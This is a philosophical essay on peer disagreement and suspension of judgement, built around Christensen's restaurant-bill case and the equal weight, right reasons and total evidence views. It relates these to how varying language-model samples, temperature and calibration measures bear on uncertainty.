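# Peer disagreement, suspension of judgement, and disagreement among AI models as a sign of uncertainty

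## Peers, suspended judgement and what disagreement might show

The epistemology of disagreement is the study of how people should respond when they learn that others, apparently as well placed to judge as they are, have reached a different view. Sextus Empiricus, the ancient sceptic, held that undecidable disputes drive us to suspend judgement. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, quoted in Kelly's *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), held much the same view, that if I have no more reason to suspect error in your mind than in mine, comparing our judgements leaves me neutral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), philosophers as a group began to study the question rigorously only in this century. Researchers on artificial intelligence have meanwhile met a related practical problem. Language models often give different answers to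 the same question, and it would be useful to know whether this variation shows which answers are wrong.

Much of the philosophical discussion goes back to a restaurant bill example in Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five people finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly. Two of them, who can both see the total, work out the shares in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each person owes $43, the other that each owes $45. They have done this many times before and nearly always agreed, and when they disagreed, each was right as often as the other. Neither is tired, neither has drunk more wine than the other, and neither felt more or less sure than usual of this sum. Christensen concludes that each should become less confident in their own figure and more confident in the other's, until they give $43 and $45 roughly equal credence.

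Suppose someone gives the same bill to a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, ten times, each in a fresh conversation. Seven answers are $43 and three are $45. All ten answers come from one system, so it is not obvious that the three $45 answers provide the information that three dissenting friends at a table of ten would.

### Who counts as a peer

Many disagreements are easy to explain. Christensen imagines a friend who thinks he probably had cereal for breakfast, when he clearly remembers bacon and eggs. She is wrong because she lacks evidence that he has. He imagines another friend who cannot understand why her child is not first violin, and parents are known to judge their own children generously. The hard cases have no such explanation. In those cases, philosophers call the parties epistemic peers, a term they use in two senses.

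For Kelly, two people are peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general intellectual virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, describe a stricter version as the usual idealisation: peers share all their evidence and are equal in the abilities and dispositions they need to interpret it. They concede that actual people rarely, if ever, meet this standard. Kelly sensibly answers this worry by treating "equal" as flexibly here as we do for height. Two people can be the same height for every ordinary purpose even if a precise enough instrument would measure a difference.

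The other sense ignores where a person's reliability comes from. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) says that you count a friend as your peer about a claim if you think that, supposing the two of you disagree about it, you are equally likely to be mistaken. He admits that this usage is nonstandard, but argues that if you think your friend would more probably be the one in error, it would be odd to call her your peer on that claim, however intelligent, honest and well informed you take her to be.

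People can be peers in one sense and not in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists factors that affect a person's chance of being right, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and distraction, and notes that strength in one may offset weakness in another. A slow, careful diner and a quick, careless one who is better at arithmetic may be right equally often. The choice of definition also affects the argument about how to respond to disagreement. Kelly holds that a peer's dissent need not undermine a belief one has reached by scrutinising the evidence thoroughly, while Elga defends the equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion counts as much as one's own. Anyone who grants that a friend is a peer in Elga's sense has already granted that, judged in advance, each is equally likely to be right if they disagree. The remaining question is whether one's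 own calculation of the bill may change that estimate.

The phrase "equally likely to be right" can also be understood in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone who is very confident that global warming is happening and thinks that Taylor, an acquaintance, is just as likely to judge the matter correctly. He fully expects her to agree. If she disagreed, he would be over 95% confident that he was right. He therefore considers Taylor his equal before he hears her view, but would not treat her as an equal in a dispute. The friends in the restaurant are equals in both senses, because their record covers the occasions on which they disagreed.

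Here, "epistemic peer" has the broad meaning of someone as likely as you to be right about the question at issue. This definition is easier to apply to machines than one based on thoughtfulness, because one can count a model's right answers, while it is unclear what would make two language models equally thoughtful.

### Belief, credence and suspension

People can disagree in their flat beliefs, as when one person takes a claim to be true and another takes it to be false. They can also disagree in their credences, which are degrees of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. In Christensen's second example, two meteorologists have the same training, the same data and equally good records, but one has a credence of 0.55 that it will rain tomorrow and the other has a credence of 0.45. They disagree even if neither of them believes that it will rain.

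A person who has considered a claim can believe it, disbelieve it, or suspend judgement, which means neither believing nor disbelieving it. Suspending judgement is different from having a credence of 0.5. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 in heads, and she believes that the chances are even. Someone else knows only that the coin is bent, not which way. His credence in heads may also be 0.5, but he suspends judgement on what the chances are. A run of eight heads would change his credence considerably but hardly change hers.

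It can also be right to suspend judgement when your credence is not 0.5. *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts* (Del Rio 2022) describes a large lottery with exactly one more winning ticket than losing tickets. A ticket-holder's credence that she will win should match the known chance, which is just above 0.5, yet she should surely suspend judgement on whether she will win. Allowing a band of credences around 0.5 doesn't help much either. Here Del Rio relies on an argument by the philosopher Jane Friedman. If you have no evidence on ten unrelated claims and give each a credence of 0.5, your credence that all ten are true must be about 0.001 (0.5 to the tenth power), and your credence that at least one is true must be about 0.999. If you may suspend on each claim for want of evidence, you may suspend on these combinations too, and with enough claims the credences will fall outside any band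 narrower than the whole range between 0 and 1. The last step is open to doubt, since 0.999 looks like a good reason to believe something, and some philosophers do defend views close to the simple translation of suspension into a credence of 0.5. But the lottery example doesn't depend on that step, and it is enough to show that suspending judgement is different from having a credence of 0.5.

Having no opinion is not suspension either. Most people have never wondered how many moons Saturn has, but that doesn't make them agnostic about it. Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, argues that suspension resembles curiosity in being an attitude towards a question that involves at least a mild interest in the answer. McGrath, replying in the same debate in *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?*, doubts that the interest is necessary. Someone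 deciding whether to dismiss an employee might deliberately stop being curious until better evidence arrives, for fear of prejudging the case, and still be suspending judgement. Friedman replies that a person who had truly lost all interest would have dropped the question. Wagner (2024), in *Committing to Indecision*, treats suspension as the act of committing oneself to being undecided. Her example is a physicist who, after decades of work, concludes that science will never establish what came before the Big Bang, and so closes the question without answering it. These differences matter little for the two friends at the restaurant, because all three accounts allow them to suspend judgement and then ask for a calculator.

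The friend's answer of "$45" changes nothing about the bill, but it bears on whether one's own arithmetic went wrong. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence: evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning was, as opposed to evidence about the question itself, such as the printed total. Christensen gives much the same account in an interview with the magazine 3:16, calling it "a weird, indirect sort of evidence". Definitions vary somewhat. Croce, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes it as evidence about the quality of one's ordinary evidence. Disagreement is only one source of higher-order evidence; others include fatigue, drink and a known bias.

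Suspension of judgement is an attitude, distinct from abstention, which is the act of declining to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor whose colleagues all regard the choice between surgery and medication as too close to call. She should suspend judgement on which is better, but she cannot abstain, because delaying surgery already means treating the patient without it. Conversely, a witness may decline to answer a question whose answer she knows. A computer system usually abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold, and the right threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and a refusal scores 0. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering scores *p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 0.8. A system that is 70% likely to be right should therefore decline, whereas a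 person with the same confidence and nothing at stake might reasonably guess.

### Where a model's different answers come from

A language model generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time rather than retrieving a stored one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The finished answer is therefore one sample from the distribution of answers the model gives to that prompt. Current models often write out long working before they answer, so a single unlucky draw early on, such as one that drops a carried digit, can change the answer from $43 to $45.

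A setting called temperature controls how random the samples are. The software divides every score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, they have about 0.84 and 0.16 at a temperature of 0.5, and about 0.60 and 0.40 at a temperature of 2. Close to zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. A user can therefore remove almost all disagreement among samples by lowering the temperature, which gives the model no new information about the bill. Ten samples are also only a rough guide to the distribution behind them. If the model would answer $43 in 70% of a very long run, a batch of ten will contain six, seven or eight such answers only about 70% of the time. When answers are sentences rather than sums, two samples may differ in wording but agree in substance, so some measures, such as semantic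 entropy, group answers by meaning first.

Models can also disagree with each other. An ensemble is a set of separately trained or deliberately perturbed models that receive the same question. Its members may differ in the random numbers used to start their training, in their training data, or in who built them. A model judge is a language model that grades or compares answers, often those of other models, and several judges may form a panel. The judges may disagree about, for example, which of two essays is better, and that question may have no single right answer.

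A model's answers can vary for more than one reason. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and more information would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from inherent randomness or, as researchers on language models often use the term, from ambiguity in the question. If a model splits its samples evenly between two birth years for a minor poet, it probably does not know the right one. But a model asked "What is the capital of Georgia?" may split its samples evenly between Tbilisi and Atlanta even though it knows both facts. The tallies look the same, but the first problem is solved by looking up the date and the second by asking which Georgia is meant. Christensen's restaurant example rules out ambiguity because the diners agree on the tip and the split beforehand. If one friend had calculated a 20% tip on the bill before tax and the other on the bill after tax, they might have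 reached different answers with no mistake in their arithmetic.

### Scoring confidence against the truth

Testing whether disagreement is a sign of error requires a way to compare a measure of uncertainty with the truth. One such comparison is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model gives ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.8, and eight are right, it is calibrated on those ten; if only five are right, it is overconfident.

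AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well an uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose three right answers have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.3 and 0.9. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer at 0.9 has a higher score than all three right answers, and the wrong answer at 0.3 has a higher score than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

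A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to everything, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Dividing all five uncertainty scores in the example by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged, since only their order matters, but the scores would no longer make sense as probabilities of error. The Brier score, which Christensen mentions as a way to establish that his two meteorologists are equally good, is sensitive to both failings. It averages the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, with rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If it rains, the forecast of 0.55 scores about 0.20 and the forecast of 0.45 about 0.30, and lower is better. One day's weather can't show who is the better forecaster, which is why Christensen gives them long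 records.

### The party and the onlooker

These tools help answer two different questions. One is what a person in the disagreement should believe about her share after calculating it as $43. Kelly stresses that this question is normative. Psychologists have found that people tend to shift their views towards those of the people around them, but this doesn't establish whether they should.

The other question is what an onlooker should conclude, such as a waiter who overhears "$43" and "$45" but has not seen the bill. Croce lists a version of this question, what laypeople should do when experts disagree, among the field's further problems. The waiter has no reasoning of his own to defend, so arguments for standing by one's own reasoning don't help him. He needs to know how often the two diners are wrong when they differ, how often they are wrong when they agree, and whether they tend to make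 mistakes on the same sums. A person who draws ten samples from a language model is in the waiter's position, while a model that must revise or repeat its answer after seeing another model's is closer to a diner's.

If the two friends reach different figures for the same share, the waiter can tell that at least one of them has made a mistake. Their agreement is also evidence for the waiter, but it doesn't guarantee that either figure is right, because both friends may have misread the same smudged digit on the bill.

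## Arguments from cases: how far a peer's dissent should move you

Unlike the waiter, who can stay neutral between $43 and $45, the diner who worked out $43 already has an opinion and must decide whether to revise it. Philosophers mostly approach her problem by describing cases of disagreement, asking which response to each seems reasonable, and looking for a principle that fits. But different cases seem to call for different responses. *How to Solve the Puzzle of Peer Disagreement* (Palmira, 2019) compares the restaurant case with a dispute between two equally careful philosophers, Rudy and Ruth, over whether there is a meaningful distinction between a priori and a posteriori justification (roughly, justification that does not depend on experience and justification that does). The diner would be dogmatic to insist on $43, but it seems fine for Rudy and Ruth each to keep defending a view,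 partly because philosophy progresses through well-developed rival theories, and few people would develop one if they had to drop it whenever a colleague objected.

### From the restaurant to equal weight

Defenders of the equal weight view take the restaurant case as their model. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) divides the view into four claims, which is useful because most critics accept some of them and reject others. In its example, you and your colleague Rory are copy-editors with similar records who check the same article against a strict style guide. You find 76 mistakes and Rory finds 70.

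He begins with peerhood, which he too ties to accuracy, deliberately leaving out whether the two people are equally well placed to believe rationally. Two people can reason impeccably from different starting assumptions and reach different answers, so disagreement needn't mean that anyone has been irrational. But only one count is correct under the style guide, so at least one of you is wrong.

Under the Independence principle, you may discount a peer's opinion only for reasons that do not rest on the disputed reasoning. You may discount Rory's count because she was up all night, but not because there are 76 mistakes and she found only 70. Lord (2014) opposes the principle in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, but grants that its purpose is obviously to stop people from dismissing a dissenter by simply assuming that they are right.

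If you have no independent reason to favour either count, you should give them equal weight. Justin borrows a calculation from the philosopher Carey to show why. Suppose you and Rory agree and are right about 80% of articles, agree and are wrong about 10%, and disagree about the remaining 10%, where each of you is right half the time. Before you hear Rory's count, yours has an 85% chance of being right. (Justin gives 80%, but that leaves out the half of the disagreements in which you are right.) Once she says 70, you know that this article belongs to the last group, and your chance falls to 50%. The mere possibility of disagreement was there all along, so it gave you no new information.

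Justin's remaining claim is that doubt about whether your belief is right should change the belief itself. He supports it with a case in which Rory is flying a small unpressurised plane to Hawaii. She works out, correctly, that she has enough fuel, and her gauge readings support this to degree 0.99. Her co-pilot Max then points out that at this altitude they risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while people still feel clear-headed, and that hypoxic pilots get such calculations right only half the time. The gauge readings haven't changed, but Rory should surely be less confident that she has enough fuel. If she stayed just as confident while thinking she shouldn't be, she would be in the uncomfortable state that philosophers call epistemic akrasia. Justin doesn't claim to have proved this step. Some philosophers deny that evidence about one's own reasoning should affect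 one's beliefs about the world, and others think it creates dilemmas in which every response is partly irrational. He concludes only that if such evidence should affect our beliefs, the conciliatory view probably follows.

When one peer believes a claim and the other disbelieves it, the equal weight view tells both to suspend judgement. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, points out that this fails when an atheist disagrees with an agnostic, because suspending judgement would mean adopting the agnostic's position. The equal weight view works better with credences. An agnostic with a credence of 0.5 that God exists and an atheist with a credence of 0.1 can both move to 0.3. Peers average their confidence rather than the content of their beliefs, so the diners need not conclude that each share is $44.

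Some simple cases make the equal weight view look almost trivially true. Kelly, who rejects that view, describes two people with equally good eyesight who stand side by side watching the end of a very close horse race. It looks to one as if Horse A won, and to the other as if Horse B did. Nearly everyone thinks that both should suspend judgement until they see more evidence, such as a photograph. Similarly, if you and I have equally reliable thermometers, and mine reads 68 degrees while yours reads 72, it would be silly for me to believe mine just because it is mine.

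Elga adds an argument that does not depend on intuitions about particular cases. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of claims, and you start with no reason to think either of you is better at it. If you could reasonably be 70% confident in each disagreement that your friend had made the mistake, then after a hundred disagreements you would expect her to have made about seventy of the mistakes and yourself about thirty. You would be extremely confident that you had the better record, even though nobody had checked any of the answers and you had only compared her verdicts with yours and counted each difference as probably her mistake. Elga thinks it absurd that this could show you to be the better judge, so he concludes that 70% was too high. The same reasoning rules out any figure above 50%.

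### If the evidence settles the matter

Kelly's main objection to the equal weight view is that it ignores who got the evidence right. His case is abstract, so this version uses weather forecasters. Ana and Ben study the same data, and Ana's credence that it will rain is 0.2 while Ben's is 0.8. The data support 0.2, as Ana has recognised, and Ben has badly overestimated the significance of some of the readings. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. But if only Ben had any reason to change his mind before they met, why should they now have to move equally far?

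In his earlier paper, *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly held that Ana need not move at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the right reasons view and sets out the argument. Before the meeting, Ana's evidence is the data. Afterwards it also includes the fact that she judged rain unlikely and the fact that Ben, an equally competent forecaster, judged it likely. The two opinions are equally strong and opposed, so they cancel out and leave only the data. Ana should therefore stay at 0.2 and Ben should come down to 0.2. Kelly also argued that counting a forecaster's opinion as well as the data would count the data twice, because her opinion comes only from reading them.

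The worry about counting twice is not very convincing. A jury can study two fingerprints at length and still learn something when a forensic expert who has looked at the same prints judges that they match. The philosopher Jonathan Matheson identified a different weakness in the argument from cancelling. Ana's confidence before the meeting depended partly on her skill at reading such data. If Ben's opinion cancels the support that her skill gave her, she has less support than before and should lose some confidence.

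Kelly later gave up the view because of a case about a mathematician. Alone in her study, she proves a conjecture that her profession regards as unresolved. The proof is sound, she recognises this, and she is practically certain of the result. She shows it to a colleague whose judgement she respects, who studies it carefully and declares it unsound. A second, a third and a fourth colleague independently reach the same verdict, and eventually the whole profession does. She would then be unreasonable to remain practically certain. If the whole profession's dissent should lower her confidence, the first colleague's should lower it a little. Otherwise she could hear each colleague's verdict in turn without losing any confidence, and still be practically certain after the whole profession had disagreed with her.

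Michael Titelbaum defends much the same verdict as the early Kelly by a different route. His Fixed Point Thesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises it, is that it is never rational to have a false belief about what rationality requires. Suppose the data make 0.2 the rational credence for Ana. Ben's dissent could undermine that credence by making it reasonable for her to think that the data do not support it. But this would be a false belief about what is rational, so according to Titelbaum she could not reasonably hold it, however many peers disagreed with her. The view has some appeal, because it is hard to see how confident people could make it rational to believe contradictions just by telling you that it was.

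The thesis is much less attractive in the restaurant case. If $43 is correct and the diner added up properly, Titelbaum's view lets her ignore her friend, but most people think she should hesitate either way. The view would also let the mathematician stay certain when her entire profession disagrees. Another common complaint is that neither Kelly's early view nor Titelbaum's gives usable advice, because Ben also thinks that he is the one who read the data correctly. What it is rational to believe and how one can tell are separate questions, so this complaint doesn't refute either view. But "keep your belief if you got it right" cannot help someone who has just found a reason to doubt that she did.

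### Counting the data and the opinions

Kelly later moved to the total evidence view, which holds that the rational credence depends on both the original evidence and the peers' opinions of it. Ana and Ben have the same total evidence once they have talked, so the same credence is rational for both. It is above 0.2, because Ben's opinion counts for something, and below 0.5, because the data count too. Ana should therefore become somewhat more confident of rain, and Ben much less confident.

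Kelly's explanation of why Ana should move at all is slightly odd. He accepts that the two opinions balance, but says that adding them increases the share of the total evidence that favours agnosticism. Balanced evidence doesn't normally have this effect. A detective who is fairly sure that the butler did it can reasonably stay fairly sure after hearing two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other. Matheson's point better explains why Ana should move. Her confidence already relied on her own competence, and Ben has given her a reason to doubt that she exercised it this time.

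Kelly gives several arguments that the original evidence must count. In one, two peers look at evidence that makes 0.3 the only rational credence in some hypothesis. Both misread it badly, and one arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They then split the difference at 0.8. If the equal weight view is right, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for them to have, although neither has had a good reason for anything near it. Kelly says rational belief shouldn't be so easy to come by. He then extends the argument to one person. If the opinions of four peers settle what the four should believe, and the opinions of two settle it for two, a lone thinker's opinion should settle it for her, and whatever credence she formed would be rational.

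The one-person argument is the weaker of the two. On Justin's version of the view, equal weight applies only when peers actually disagree, and nobody has challenged the lone thinker, so she has no reason to set her evidence aside. The case of the two who settle on 0.8 is harder to answer, and conciliatory philosophers have given two replies. One is that the pair are reasonable. If a logician makes a subtle error in a proof, and a capable colleague checks it and finds nothing wrong, the logician may reasonably be confident in the result, because the evidence that misled him is still evidence.

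The other reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Christensen, separates a reasonable response from a reasonable belief. Jack, who has three cats and two dogs, hears a bump in the night and irrationally concludes that there is an intruder in his house. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and infers that the intruder is downstairs. That is the right inference given what he already thinks, but his belief is still irrational. In the same way, splitting the difference may be the right response to a disagreement even if it leaves both people with a credence that was never well founded. This seems to me the better reply, but it limits the equal weight view to how disagreement should change credences and leaves open which credences are rational overall.

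Kelly also notes that opinions and litmus paper become evidence in the same way. I treat red litmus paper as evidence of an acid, and my weather forecaster's expectation of rain as evidence of rain, because each is a reliable indicator. So why should the paper count for nothing as soon as two people disagree? A defender of equal weight can answer that the paper is still evidence, but each person's opinion already takes its colour into account, and the disagreement casts doubt on whether they interpreted it correctly. This answer is good when all the evidence is hard to interpret, but weaker when some of it is easy, as Kelly's discussion of absurd answers shows.

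Peers' opinions count for more as their number grows. Kelly says they gradually swamp the original evidence, and with a very large number of peers, the total evidence view and the equal weight view recommend almost the same thing. If a great many generally reliable people independently committed the same fallacy, it would even be reasonable for them to believe its conclusion. But this depends on the opinions being independent. The philosopher G. A. Cohen observed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation nearly all accepted the distinction between analytic truths (which depend on meaning alone) and synthetic truths (which depend on how things are), while those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it, and he could not believe this was an accident. A student who believes something because her teacher does adds nothing to the evidence that the teacher's belief already provided. Opinions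 can also be dependent without a causal link. Kelly credits Hartry Field with the observation that if two people are bound to respond to given evidence in the same way, their agreement is one piece of evidence, not two, even if they have never met.

The total evidence view also fits the horse race. Each spectator began with different evidence, which was how the finish looked from where they stood. Once they have told each other what they saw, both know that Horse A seemed to win from one position and Horse B from the other. They have no other evidence, so both should suspend judgement. The case therefore gives no reason to prefer either Kelly's view or the equal weight view over the other.

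Kelly also replies to Elga, whose argument works against anyone who says that you may always be 70% confident that your friend is mistaken. Kelly recommends no fixed percentage. The evidence will favour you in some disagreements and your friend in others, so a policy of counting every disagreement against her is never reasonable. But he thinks Elga's conclusion goes too far if it means that you can never downgrade a peer because of what she says about disputed questions. Suppose you meet someone at the first session of a seminar and take her to be your equal. For the rest of the term she defends views you reject with what seem to you flimsy arguments, and she replies weakly to objections. By the end you no longer regard her as a peer. This may be reasonable, although Kelly admits that a listener too dogmatic to appreciate good arguments would feel the same. The example is persuasive, but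 it depends on your having heard her reasons, which Elga's case did not allow. If you could compare only her verdicts with your own, you would still have no ground for thinking that you are the better judge.

### An absurd answer

Suppose the friend at the restaurant says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen and Elga both think you may more or less dismiss her answer, even though she is as good at arithmetic as you are. Kelly thinks this case is a mild problem for their views and that his own explains it easily. On his view, your knowledge that the total is less than $450 is so much stronger as evidence than your friend's opinion that her opinion hardly matters.

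Jennifer Lackey bases her justificationist view on such cases. In her example, she and a colleague, Harry, are working out how many people from their department will attend a conference. Two are going on Wednesday and two on Thursday, so she says that makes four, since two and two are four. "But 2+2 does not equal 4," Harry replies. Lackey thinks it would be ridiculous to suspend judgement, or even to become noticeably less sure. She argues that the right response depends on how strongly justified your belief was before you heard the objection. The diner's belief in the restaurant case was only moderately justified, so she agrees with the equal weight view that the diner should lose a great deal of confidence. But her belief that two and two are four was so strongly justified that Harry's denial is evidence against his being a peer. She also has personal information that breaks the tie, because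 she knows that she is sincere, sober and paying attention, and knows much less about Harry's condition. One of them must be malfunctioning badly, and she concludes that it is more likely to be Harry.

Christensen's lottery case suggests that strong justification for a belief isn't what entitles you to dismiss a peer's dissent. You have one ticket in a lottery of a million. It carries three six-digit numbers, and their sum is your entry. I add them up, compare the total with the winning number, and find that you have lost. I was already almost certain of this, and now I am more so. Then you finish adding and say that you have won. My prior justification is very strong, yet I shouldn't conclude that you have gone mad. As a rough calculation, suppose that each of us makes a slip in one sum out of a hundred. The chance that your ticket wins and I have slipped is a hundredth of a millionth. The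 chance that it loses and your slip happens to produce the winning number is about the same. So once we disagree, the two explanations are about equally likely, and my earlier near-certainty gives me no reason to favour my own answer.

The $450 answer and Harry's remark are different because the two peers are not equally likely to have made an ordinary slip. The diner can see that $450 is more than the total without relying on the calculation that produced $43. Hardly anybody makes an honest mistake about two and two, so Harry is probably joking, confused or unwell, and I know more about whether I am any of those things than about whether he is. Both reasons are consistent with the Independence principle, so a defender of equal weight can use them too. I think Lackey's intuitions about extreme cases are right, but the personal information explains them and the strength of the justification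 adds little. The flight to Hawaii supports this. Rory was highly justified in believing that she had enough fuel, but it would be dangerous for her to dismiss the warning about oxygen on that ground.

### The first-person standpoint

All these arguments treat the two opinions roughly as an onlooker would, which some philosophers think is the mistake. David Enoch, as Justin reports him, argues that anyone deciding what to believe has to start from her own beliefs and methods, because she has nothing else to start from. When I look at the thermometers, I compare two readings. But when I disagree with Rory, I compare what I take to be the fact that there are 76 mistakes with her belief that there are 70, rather than comparing her belief with mine. So I naturally count this as her error. According to Feldman and Warfield, Ralph Wedgwood similarly holds that it is rational to have a "fundamental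 trust" in one's own moral intuitions, and impossible to have the same sort of trust in other people's. If so, both parties to a moral dispute may reasonably be more confident in their own view than in their peer's.

Enoch still thinks that dissent should make me less confident in the disputed claim, in Rory's reliability and in my own, but that it should reduce my estimate of her reliability more. How much more depends on what else I justifiably believe. In the dispute about the weather, Ana might reasonably end up at 0.3 and Ben at 0.7. Elga's argument is a direct objection to this view, which allows each of them to treat disagreement alone as evidence of being the more reliable judge. Enoch accepts this consequence because he thinks that if we could trust our own abilities only as far as an independently checked record supports, we would soon be unable to trust them at all.

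Justin objects that Enoch counts the disagreement twice. He says I can treat it as a reason to lower my confidence in the claim or as a reason to lower my opinion of Rory, but not both. This objection is weak, because the same evidence can support both changes. A doctor who gets a surprising test result may reasonably worry a little more about the disease and trust the laboratory a little less. Enoch does need to defend favouring yourself over a peer, and here Justin has a better point, taken from the philosopher Gurpreet Rattan. Trusting your own faculties is a sensible response to the general fact that people make mistakes, but a peer's dissent shows something more specific, that one of you has made a mistake this time. You can accept that and still trust your faculties in general, so you don't have to choose between favouring yourself and falling into scepticism.

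Self-trust also needs a limit. A novice reasons from her own first-person standpoint, like anybody else, but she should still defer to an expert because she has evidence that the expert knows more. The diner's evidence that her friend is as good at arithmetic as she is belongs to her standpoint too, so reasoning from that standpoint doesn't obviously favour $43.

Peter van Inwagen gives a different reason for standing firm, suggesting that I may have some insight that I cannot put into words and that my peer lacks. Feldman replies with a case in which you and I have comparable eyesight and are looking out of a window at a college quad. I seem to see the dean standing in the middle of it, and you see nobody there. Each of us has private evidence, since we cannot share our visual experiences, but we should both still be much less sure than we were. Private evidence would justify standing firm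 only if I had some reason to think that mine was better than yours.

### Denying a well-known event

Nearly every reply to the steadfast philosophers has tacitly relied on the Independence principle, so it matters whether the principle is true. Kelly tests it with a Holocaust denier. I have a great deal of evidence that the Holocaust happened, and I meet someone who says it did not because he is grossly ignorant of that evidence. Obviously I shouldn't become less confident. The natural justification for dismissing him is all my evidence that the Holocaust happened, but the principle requires me to set that evidence aside. Kelly doubts that I would then have much left to justify dismissing him.

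Justin changes the case so that the denier doesn't seem simply ignorant. Rory, our copy-editor, mentions over lunch that she has read an article about the Black Death. Max, now a colleague at the magazine and normally her equal on common historical knowledge, says he doesn't believe the pandemic ever happened. He isn't drunk and doesn't seem tired.

Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, argues that the Independence principle, properly understood, does not have the bad consequences that people fear. He replies that Rory has independent reasons to discount Max's claim that the Black Death is a fiction. People often misjudge restaurant bills, but sane, educated people hardly ever sincerely reach a conclusion like Max's. He is much more likely to be joking, to be paying off a silly bet, or to have taken a drug. Rory can think of these explanations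 without using her historical evidence, and she knows that none of them applies to her.

Kelly finds this too artificial, because nobody really dismisses a denier in such a roundabout way. Lord's somewhat deeper objection is that even if the roundabout reasoning works, the direct reasoning seems legitimate too, and a principle that forbids it must be false. Justin accepts part of this and narrows the principle, so that learning of a disagreement casts doubt only on the reasoning that the peerhood covers. Rory and Max are peers on common historical knowledge, so Rory isn't entitled to argue that everyone learns about the Black Death at school. But she may use what she learned from an article she has read that goes beyond common knowledge.

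I don't think this helps much. Rory would be just as right to dismiss Max if she had never opened the magazine. Justin admits that Max might have read the same article, in which case she could not appeal to it, but his denial would be no more credible. Justin also leaves open whether something she vividly remembers from school belongs to the common stock. Christensen's reply applies in the same way to all of these variations, because none of them makes it more likely that Max is sincere and well. The reply may be an artificial description of Rory's thinking, but the question is what would justify her in dismissing Max, and people often have good reasons that they never spell out.

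Narrowing the principle helps more in other cases. Moon (2016), in *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement*, offers new counterexamples, and Justin retells one of them. A reliable source tells Rory that David is at a party and that Peter's beliefs about where David is are unreliable. At the party she meets Peter, who tells her that David stayed at home. She can reasonably ignore him, even though she relies on the same testimony that led her to believe David was there. Moon adds an exception to the principle for premises about the other person's reliability. Justin thinks the exception is unnecessary, because what Rory heard about Peter supports distrusting him regardless of what it also shows about David. But suppose Peter says instead that her drink contains a drug that ruins people's ability to reason from two-part statements, and that her source had told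 her, in a single statement, that David was there and that the party had no drugs. She cannot now reason from that statement to the conclusion that her drink is fine, because Peter has called that kind of reasoning into question.

The principle's wording is also ambiguous in another way. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, notes that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" can refer to a particular episode of reasoning or to a type of reasoning. If it means the episode, the diner can redo the sum in her head and use the result against her friend, but if it means the type, she cannot use the new result, because the second attempt uses the same method. Neither reading is obviously right, since repeating the sum would catch a digit she forgot to carry but not a mistaken belief about how to work out 20%.

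### Can both of them be reasonable?

In the cases so far, there was a right answer and someone had missed it. Kelly describes a disagreement that seems different. Two people have the same evidence for a hypothesis, but one has a credence of 0.7 and the other's is slightly lower. Each thinks that both credences are reasonable, and thought so before they met. It is hard to see why learning the other's credence should force either of them to change their own.

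Kelly thinks that a defender of equal weight has to say that this situation is impossible, and so has to accept the uniqueness thesis, which says that for any body of evidence and any claim, exactly one level of confidence is rational. This thesis is very strong. Bayesians, who represent rational belief by probabilities and update them on new evidence, need starting probabilities, and uniqueness would mean that only one set of these is rational and that the slightest departure from it is a failing. Even stricter Bayesians, who think that some coherent starting points are unreasonable, usually don't go that far. Gideon Rosen argues instead from ordinary experience that a jury's division over a difficult case doesn't by itself show that any juror is being unreasonable.

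Feldman and Warfield warn against relying too heavily on such judgements. We may be assuming that the jurors don't really have the same evidence, since they noticed and remembered different things. Or we may be calling a belief justified when we mean only that it is plausible. Several philosophers, most prominently Roger White, have argued for the uniqueness thesis, but the question remains unsettled.

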